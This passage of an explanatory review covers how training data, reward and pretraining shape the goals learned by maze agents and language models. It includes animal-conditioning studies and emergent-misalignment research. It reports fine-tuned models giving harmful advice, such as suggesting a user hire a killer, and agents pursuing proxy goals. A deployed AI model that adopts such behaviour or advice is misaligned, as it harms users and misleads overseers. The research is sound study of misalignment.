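Two per cent is not a general threshold, because the mouse in the maze was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

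Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze tasks, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, with levels drawn at random, stopped producing the wrong goal.

| Task | Usual levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
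| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents were still competent, but they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

These shares apply to a fixed amount of training, 200 million moves in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in the third. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training for up to 1,500 million moves. The agents gradually stopped preferring the dish when the share was 0.1%, but the extra training helped much less when it was smaller.

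This is roughly what the formula predicts. 1,500 million moves at a share of 0.01% include less experience of separating levels than 200 million moves at 0.1%, and agents with that much experience still preferred the dish. The agents might also have become harder to change as training went on, which would have the same effect.

The dish task also gives some of the best evidence that easier proxies take more evidence to displace. The agent saw each maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six grids showed the dish while one showed the cheese. When only one grid showed the dish, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with few levels that separated the dish from the cheese. The extra grids added no information, but they made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. Amplifying a shortcut in classification has a similar effect.

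### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Ordinary training can leave an agent failing in rare levels because they hardly affect average reward. Suppose the most an agent can earn in any level is 1, and an agent that seeks the corner earns 1 in 99% of levels and nothing in the rest. Its average regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, is 0.01. If training ends once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof shows that an agent with the wrong goal can meet the stopping condition, but not that training will produce one.

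They propose minimising the agent's worst-case regret instead, an objective called minimax regret. While the agent trains, a second program looks for levels where its regret is high. For the corner-seeking agent, the program would choose only separating levels, which would raise the average regret in training from 0.01 to 1. If the agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, including one made up entirely of a rare kind.

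In practice, the program keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates, so the agent can train many times on a level it would have seen only once under random sampling. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls, which can turn one separating level into many.

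In the corner task, every method of this kind taught the agent to seek the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals. When ACCEL used exact regrets, calculated by a program that solved each level, it worked well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such levels, down to one in 100,000.

Choosing the levels where the agent earns the least reward would not be enough. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels had the cheese walled off for most of the shares tested, and the agent learns nothing from such levels. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no agent could have earned more.

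But regret is difficult to estimate without a program that can solve the level. The usual estimate replaces the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent has ever earned on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. Separating levels have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward in them by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL passed over the levels the agent most needed.

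*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in existing estimates and proposes using the agent's own predictions of future reward. If the agent predicts a high reward at some point and then does much worse, it has probably missed an opportunity. This estimate improved training in the paper's mazes. Because the predictions can be too optimistic about impossible levels, the method sets the estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This could be a problem when the agent has learned the wrong goal. An agent that always goes to the dish never solves a level where the cheese is elsewhere, so the estimate for that level would stay at zero.

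No method can amplify evidence that never appears. When no initial levels separated the proxy from the intended goal, ACCEL failed if its edits had to preserve the type of level, but succeeded if they could move the cheese anywhere. In the successful case, the designer did not need to know about the proxy, but had to provide an editor that could create levels separating the two goals and a reward that was correct in those levels.

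### Gradual change and the order of training

The crossover formula predicts a sudden switch because it compares rules that use entirely separate features. Real networks can combine features, and the networks Marty and colleagues trained used both colour and shape near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues describe their models' behaviour as a weighted average of two methods, with the weights changing fastest near the crossover. Similarly, an agent could keep some tendency to pursue a proxy after it starts to favour the intended goal, like the mouse that sought both the cheese and the corner.

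A network may also need more data than the formula predicts before it switches to a more complex rule. In the earlier experiment, networks memorised the exceptions to a simple feature instead of learning the perfect features. There may have been too little data to justify features that complex, or there may have been enough and gradient descent failed to find them. Measuring the description lengths would distinguish these explanations.

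The formula also doesn't account for the order of the examples. Brown and Young found that an agent's first goal can persist through later training and inhibit it from learning a new one. A thousand separating levels might therefore keep the agent from learning a proxy if they were mixed in from the start, but fail to remove the proxy if they came at the end.

Even the number of separating levels can overstate how much evidence an agent gets. In the dish task, an episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches the dish or the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the dish first earns nothing in a separating level and never discovers that the cheese would have earned a reward.

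## What reward can and cannot reinforce

Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only if the agent already produces it sometimes and the training program can connect it with the reward that follows. For example, if the mouse in the dish task occasionally reached the cheese first, training could make that choice more frequent.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose an agent at a fork goes left with probability *p*. The left path earns a reward *R* and the right path earns nothing, so the average reward is *pR*. The network sets *p* through a score *z*, called a logit, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises the logit in proportion to the slope of the average reward:

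$$\frac{d(pR)}{dz} = p(1-p)\,R.$$

This is the policy gradient for a single choice. It equals *R*/4 when the agent goes left half the time, but only about *R*/1000, 250 times less, when it goes left once in a thousand times. The gradient is smaller because the rare choice occurs 500 times less often, though each occurrence moves the logit about twice as far. The table gives training time in units where the step size times *R* is 1.

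| Starting probability | Push compared with an even choice | Time until the agent goes left half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 1,013 |

These figures are averages. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of going left on each attempt has a 61% chance of never going left in 500 attempts, and it learns nothing about the left path until it does.

Rarity matters even more when a more common behaviour earns the same reward. Suppose an agent follows a proxy goal in 10% of episodes, the intended goal in 0.1%, and neither in the rest, and that following either goal earns a reward of 1. With several options, the slope for option *i* is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If training follows these slopes until unrewarded behaviour has fallen to 1%, the agent follows the proxy in about 99% of episodes and the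 intended goal in 0.03%. The intended goal becomes rarer than at the start, even though following it always earned full reward. As in gradient starvation, success with one goal removes the pressure to learn the other, but here the two goals differ only in how often the agent followed them at first.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly. They rewarded language models only for producing one exact line from a film. Before the reinforcement learning, they primed a copy of each model by training it on examples that included the line.

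| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Primed: before | Primed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Differences between rows could reflect the size or design of the models. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem because both copies started from the same model. The researchers also made copies that almost never produced the line, which all stayed at zero.

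### Raccoons, pigs and hamsters

Animals also bring existing behaviour to a task, and it can interfere with what a trainer rewards. By 1961 Keller and Marian Breland had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to drop coins into a metal box to get food. It rubbed a single coin against the inside of the box and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

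Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. Over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, too slowly to earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the habit. The Brelands recognised these acts as how pigs normally handle food, and called the change instinctive drift.

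The policy gradient cannot explain this drift. A pig that roots at a coin gets its food later than one that carries the coin straight to the bank, so reward should favour carrying. Classical conditioning is a plausible explanation. After many pairings with food, the coin itself may have prompted the behaviour that food prompts. Plain reinforcement learning in a network has no such second process. The Brelands also selected their cases from many failures and used no comparison groups.

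In experiments published in 1973 and 1975, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth gave hungry hamsters food, rewarding each hamster for one particular act. Digging, scrabbling at a wall and rearing up on the hind legs became more frequent when rewarded, while face washing, scratching and scent marking changed little.

Hunger and unfamiliar surroundings both reduce face washing in hamsters, which might explain why reward increases it less than other acts. To test this, Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, used well-fed hamsters in their home cages. She rewarded four for rearing, four for scrabbling and four for face washing. Each hamster earned a sunflower seed for about every second it spent on the act, and those that did well later had to do more for each seed. Hamsters rewarded for rearing or scrabbling soon did so almost continuously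 and routinely collected 90 or more seeds in 20 minutes. Those rewarded for face washing increased it only slightly. When the reward was strips of nest paper, face washing hardly changed.

Face washing and scrabbling started at similar rates in the seed experiment, so rarity does not explain the result. When Shettleworth sprayed five more hamsters with water, they washed much more, but rewarding them with nest paper did not increase their washing further. Delay may have contributed at first, because the animals tended to finish washing before they collected a seed. They later learned to interrupt themselves, and their washing bouts became shorter. This suggests that they had connected washing with seeds, yet they still did not wash much more.

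If two choices have the same probability and the same reward, the policy gradient for a single choice pushes them equally. The hamster results show that this rule omits something important about animal learning. Shettleworth also reports that punishment affected face washing more than rearing, whereas food affected rearing more. This resembles the crossover that defines selective association, although it is harder to compare an increase under reward with a decrease under punishment than to compare two aversions.

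### Delayed rewards

Most reinforcement learning programs give less weight to later rewards. If the discount is 0.95 per step, a reward *k* steps away counts for $0.95^k$ of its value:

| Steps until the reward | Share of its value that counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward 100 steps away must be about 100 times as large as one 10 steps away to count equally. But the designer chooses the discount factor, and at 0.999 a reward 100 steps away keeps 90% of its value.

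A weaker discount makes it harder to tell which move led to the reward. Suppose each of 100 moves independently adds or removes one point, and the program receives only the total. The other 99 moves obscure the effect of the first, so measuring it takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as it would with only one other move. The difficulty of dividing credit for an outcome among earlier actions is called the credit assignment problem. A critic can reduce it. Once the critic has learned that the square next to the cheese leads to reward, reaching that square can count as success, and the critic can learn the value of earlier squares in the same way, one at a time.

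Reward can reinforce an act that wasn't needed to earn it. The Brelands trained chickens to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds to get food, and more than half developed a strong habit of scratching the platform while they waited. The Brelands advertised this as dancing. One bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day. Chickens scratch to look for food, but the scratching also regularly came just before the reward, so the food may have reinforced it by accident.

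In ordinary conditioning, animals learn less as the delay between a stimulus and its consequence grows, and a gap of a minute can prevent learning. Taste aversion is an exception. In experiments in the 1960s, rats that drank flavoured water and received X-rays several hours later still learned to avoid the flavour. Seligman likewise came to dislike béarnaise sauce after falling ill about six hours after eating it.

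The bias in Garcia's crossed experiment may help rats learn despite this delay. In six hours a rat might taste two foods but encounter hundreds of sights and sounds. If all these events shared the blame for its illness, each would receive very little. A rat that considers only tastes has two candidates, which makes the credit assignment problem much smaller. The bias cannot be the whole explanation, since the rat must also retain some trace of the taste for hours. Taste aversion is also classical conditioning, so it shows that an animal can link a cue to a late outcome, which is easier than working out which of many actions caused the outcome.

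Many of the language-model experiments below used GRPO, which does not discount delayed rewards. It compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same credit, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. An early decisive step therefore loses no credit because of the delay before the reward, but a useless digression in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Anything that happens after the reward is calculated earns no credit.

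### Improvement from random rewards

Rewarding a model at random can raise its accuracy, even though the rewards carry no information about whether an answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label. Random and incorrect-label rewards often did nothing for Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

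Shao and colleagues proposed that training had amplified Qwen's existing habit of writing computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. They attributed the rise to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the limit is 1.02, so it doesn't restrict the token's rise, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates might therefore favour tokens that were already likely.

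Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they removed it.

The models may also have memorised the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a newly released set of problems. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable.

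Evidence from inside the model supports their account. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with incorrect rewards made Qwen more confident in the answers to leaked problems but worse at predicting the full text, including the problem. They also copied internal activity from a trained model into the original, which restored much of the accuracy gain in Qwen but very little in Llama. Strengthening or weakening particular units could raise or lower Qwen's performance on the leaked problems.

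Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised tests of the same models. A few of the trained models did worse than the original when properly tested. Wu and colleagues found that one cause was putting each question in a standard chat format, which sharply reduced the original Qwen's accuracy. Much of the apparent progress was the model learning to cope with that format.

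These criticisms weaken the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but newer experiments suggest that leaked answers and poor baselines do not explain every gain. Chen and colleagues obtained similar gains with a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's answers. That is not a clean counterexample, because both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen the test. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by testing OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained copies of the model saved at different points in its pretraining:

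| Point in pretraining | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Not given here | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of the main stage | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly into a final stage on selected data | 13.5% | Not given here | 26.8 points |

The last figure depends on luck. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the others gained far less. Across twelve copies from the final stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues often highlight the best run, but the averages are better evidence because choosing the best run requires the correct answers, which training on random rewards was meant to withhold.

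Another experiment trained two saved copies of a model, one earlier and one later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With a second set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Both copies saw identical examples, so how often a model produces good answers cannot be the only thing that affects how much it improves. Some networks are closer than others to a useful change in behaviour.

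Random rewards can also make a model worse. When Clay and colleagues used them to train a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics questions, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its other abilities remained largely intact. Training on 10,000 varied questions destroyed its abilities more generally. A 2026 review, *Checking the Checkers*, describes the cause of the gains from random rewards as unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, question formats and training settings. Random rewards cannot favour right answers over wrong ones, so any consistent improvement must come from the starting model, the questions or the training procedure.

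### Habits present before training

Even when the reward is informative, what a model already does affects how much it learns. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

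The original Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned failing attempts, set intermediate targets and worked backwards from the answer. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues showed worked examples of them to Llama before reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included abandoning failed attempts. Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers worked equally well. When meaningless filler replaced the reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

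In models that had seen all four habits, reward then made checking and abandoning failed attempts more common, and working backwards and setting intermediate targets less common. This is more orderly than instinctive drift, in which a habit grew even though it delayed the reward. The experiment gives strong evidence that early habits can determine how much a model learns from reward, at least for these small models and this game.

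Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied which policy training reaches when many policies would succeed. They trained one language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy supplied answers. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

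A smaller experiment shows why. A network had to label images of handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network initially answers "4" with probability 30%, "8" with probability 10% and an odd digit otherwise. If training keeps only the rewarded answers and rescales them, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. Always answering "8" would earn the same reward but would change the network more. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, makes this precise:

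$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here π₀ gives the original probabilities and π the new ones. The rescaled probabilities are 1.3 bits from the original ones, while always answering "8" is 3.3 bits away. Supervised training can push a network towards "8", or any other even digit, if the supplied labels use it. Reinforcement learning works with the network's own answers, so it tends to strengthen those that were already likely. It can also change their proportions, as in the earlier calculation, where the proxy's lead grew.

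Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a trained model had moved from the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to match the original network as closely as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do by default.

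### Creating new behaviour

These results have led some researchers to argue that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. Clay and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others that compared models before and after training. The trained models did better when given a few attempts per problem, but the original models caught up when given many. This would happen if, for example, training raised the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 90%, because the original model would still have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

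But reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that was almost absent at first. The agents in mazes started with random weights and still learned to navigate to their goals, because even random movement sometimes reached a nearby object, and each success made slightly better behaviour more likely. Animal trainers use the same principle when they reward a series of easier acts first. The Brelands' pigs, for example, began with one coin close to the bank.

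Clay and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a hard mathematics problem that their model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, whereas giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour almost absent from the starting model. The result does not fully establish this, because the model already solved the problem occasionally. When they trained a copy whose success rate they had first reduced to zero, it learned to complete more of the intermediate steps but never reached the answer. The method also required the researchers to know which steps lead to the solution.

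Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can do better than its best early attempts. After training with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher average reward than the best of 16 answers from the original model, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the better behaviour was absent from the original model, because an answer with a 1% probability has an 85% chance of not appearing among them. Longer training may create new behaviour if each stage makes the next one reachable, but more training alone does not help when no attempt earns a reward.

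### Near and distant goals

These limits should favour goals that an agent can soon achieve with behaviour it already has. Suppose an agent can either collect a point every ten moves or spend a hundred moves building something worth twenty points. With a discount factor of 0.95 per move, the twenty points are worth about 0.12 points at the start, less than the 0.60 points from the first single point alone. Even with no discount, the agent may never complete the longer task by chance, and it would then have no experience of the larger reward.

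The evidence for this claim is strongest for behaviour. The policy gradient and the discount follow from the equations, and the film-line experiment shows the effect of rarity in real models. The evidence about goals is more indirect, because none of these language-model experiments tested what the trained models would pursue when a near-term goal and a distant one call for different behaviour.

Two agents can also behave identically in training while pursuing different goals. An agent that values only the next reward and one that values rewards far in the future might both take the nearest coin, if that is best for both. Their actions would then be equally common and earn equal credit at equal delays, so neither limit would favour one goal over the other. Nor would closeness to the starting model, if it is measured only by outputs on the training tasks. Reward restricts which behaviour training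 can produce, but several goals may fit that behaviour, and what the network learned earlier can influence which one it acquires.

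## How pretraining changes which goals are easy

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text before it is fine-tuned. Predicting text well requires computing many of its properties, such as whether a passage is sarcastic or whether a speaker means harm. During fine-tuning, the model only has to connect a property it already computes to a new response, whereas a network with random weights would have to learn to compute the property from the fine-tuning examples alone.

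This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn an intended rule. In the earlier crossover example, the intended rule took 2,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut, and 10,000 examples were needed to make up the difference. If pretraining cuts the difference to 100 bits, 500 examples are enough. If pretraining makes the intended rule take fewer bits than the shortcut, the network should learn it from the start. But pretraining can equally make a proxy goal easy to learn, because what it makes easy depends on what helps to predict text, not on what a later designer wants.

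### Measuring how easily a network can extract a property

Researchers test whether a network computes some property by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's internal activity. A probe's accuracy can be misleading. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023) cites experiments in which probes did almost as well on random representations as on pretrained ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They measured both with the prequential coding described at the start, in which a probe that learns from few examples gives a short message.

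*MultiContrievers* (2024) turns this into a ratio called extractability:

$$\text{extractability} = \frac{\text{bits needed with uniform guesses}}{\text{bits needed with the probe's predictions}}.$$

For example, encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits with uniform guesses. If a probe learns one property so quickly that encoding its labels takes 100 bits, the extractability is 10. A property whose labels take 500 bits has an extractability of 2, even if both probes end up equally accurate.

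In 2021, Charles Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict which features a language model would rely on after fine-tuning by combining how extractable each feature was after pretraining with how much evidence in the fine-tuning data favoured it. These two factors correspond to availability and predictivity in the shortcut experiments, except that here pretraining had set the availability.

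Pretraining makes some tasks easier than others. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that a probe should measure how much a representation helps with a specific task. By their measure, fastText, a simple set of word vectors, gives a better inductive bias than BERT, an early pretrained transformer, on some tasks.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

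These studies concern features that a model uses to label sentences. Another experiment showed that pretraining can also affect how far a newly trained behaviour spreads. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw, without comment or explanation.

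The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of similar tasks, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. On eight selected questions, another language model judged about 20% of its answers harmful, and none of the original GPT-4o's. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

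| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | About 20% |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Compliance with openly harmful requests | No similar effect |

The second row is the most informative control. Its answers are the same as in the first row, so the code alone cannot explain the harmful advice. The rows differ in what the answers imply about whoever wrote them. Flawed code suggests a careless or malicious programmer when it is slipped into a stranger's software, but a helpful one when it is supplied as an example for a class.

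Bayes' rule makes this reasoning precise. Suppose the pretrained model could continue a conversation in the manner of a helpful assistant or a malicious one, and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of helpfulness. Suppose also that each training answer is *r* times as probable from the malicious assistant. After *n* independent examples,

$$\text{odds of malice} = 10^{-6} \times r^{\,n}.$$

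If a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a benign one to produce unrequested flaws, *r* is 10, and six examples raise the odds that the assistant is malicious from one in a million to even. If the user asks for the flaws, both assistants would supply them, so *r* is 1 and the odds stay at one in a million even after 6,000 examples.

A third possibility is an assistant that is helpful in everything except code, where it secretly adds flaws. It fits the data as well as the malicious assistant does, so the examples cannot change the odds between the two. If this kind of assistant is rarer in text than a generally malicious one, the generally malicious assistant should remain more likely. This calculation is idealised, since gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule, but it shows how training on identical code could lead models to generalise differently.

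The result is weaker evidence about goals than about behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful answers as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and distinguish them from goal misgeneralisation. A model that gives harmful advice a fifth of the time does not reliably bring about any particular outcome. The experiment does show that a narrow set of examples can change behaviour in situations the examples never covered, and that the direction of the change depends on what the model already associates with those examples.

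### Selecting a character

The most common explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned to imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning replaces the usual assistant with a worse character or mixes the two.

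Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, then ranked its 2.1 million components by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice. Finally, they tested the top 1,000 by strengthening or weakening each one.

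Ten components had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most powerful one is active in ordinary text when a morally questionable character is speaking, and several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the most powerful component made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is good causal evidence that fine-tuning used components related to characters. It does not show that a single character took over, because no component alone reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits.

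Reinforcement learning produced a similar result. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate advice or insecure code. The model became misaligned in many unrelated areas and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. The reward was a single number, with no description of a character. Since reward can only strengthen what a model already produces, the broader misbehaviour most likely came from something learned in pretraining.

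Even harmless examples can have this effect if they suggest a persona. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues list *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) among the studies that have induced emergent misalignment, and note that it used individually innocuous facts that together implied a persona.

### Other explanations

Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment even in models without safety training. Betley and colleagues found it in a pretrained model that had received no other training before the fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. The rates for the pretrained model are uncertain, because it answered every question with code and the researchers had to judge whether its programs contained harmful content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) explains the effect as fine-tuning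 eroding a model's safety training. This erosion may add to the effect in ordinary models, but it cannot be necessary.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each of 822 user prompts and the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to be evil, harmful answers had no consistent relationship with distance.

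They also compared the internal direction associated with misalignment across fine-tuned models. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A single evil persona shared by both models would not produce this result.

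The correlation is less impressive than it first appears, because Li and colleagues averaged scores within groups of prompts and reported the network layer with the best result, though many other layers gave similar results. Their findings also allow for several characters, each suited to particular situations. For example, a model could have learned about malicious programmers and reckless doctors separately. If so, the character account predicts little unless researchers can say in advance which character a dataset will select, whereas distance gives a prediction before fine-tuning starts.

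Neither explanation settles why models don't learn the narrow rule, "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally". Perhaps they would learn it if training took a different path. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) by varying the learning schedule, which changes the step size during training. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that learned the advice as well as the others but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

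*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of its 29 schedules achieved this. With 24 test questions, some runs appeared up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale, but with 320 questions about harmful behaviour the largest difference was about two points. The better a run had learned the financial advice, the worse its alignment was. This supports the view that the broad rule is easier to reach than the narrow one. Earlier work by Anna Soligo and others, which Zhang and colleagues cite, also supports it. But all the runs used the same model and dataset, and changing the step size is only one way to change the route training takes.

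### How stable the effect is

The reported misalignment rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers, changing only the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd data, which produced a rate of 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for answers about excrement. A low rate after training on harmful data could therefore reflect the oddness of the data more than its harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most popular answers from a chemistry forum, although the least popular answers caused more.

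The effect also varies between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on prompts outside the training domain. They scored each change in behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Average change |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
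| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in the most capable models. These results showed no clear relationship with size, and the two most recent models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, may be a special case because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched. Ministral-3-14B, at the top of the table, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

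After training on insecure code, the models Domingues and colleagues tested scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The training still increased discriminatory answers by 0.18 on their scale, so the eight questions did not detect every change. The original result for GPT-4o still holds, but its 20% rate is a poor guide to how the same data would affect another model.

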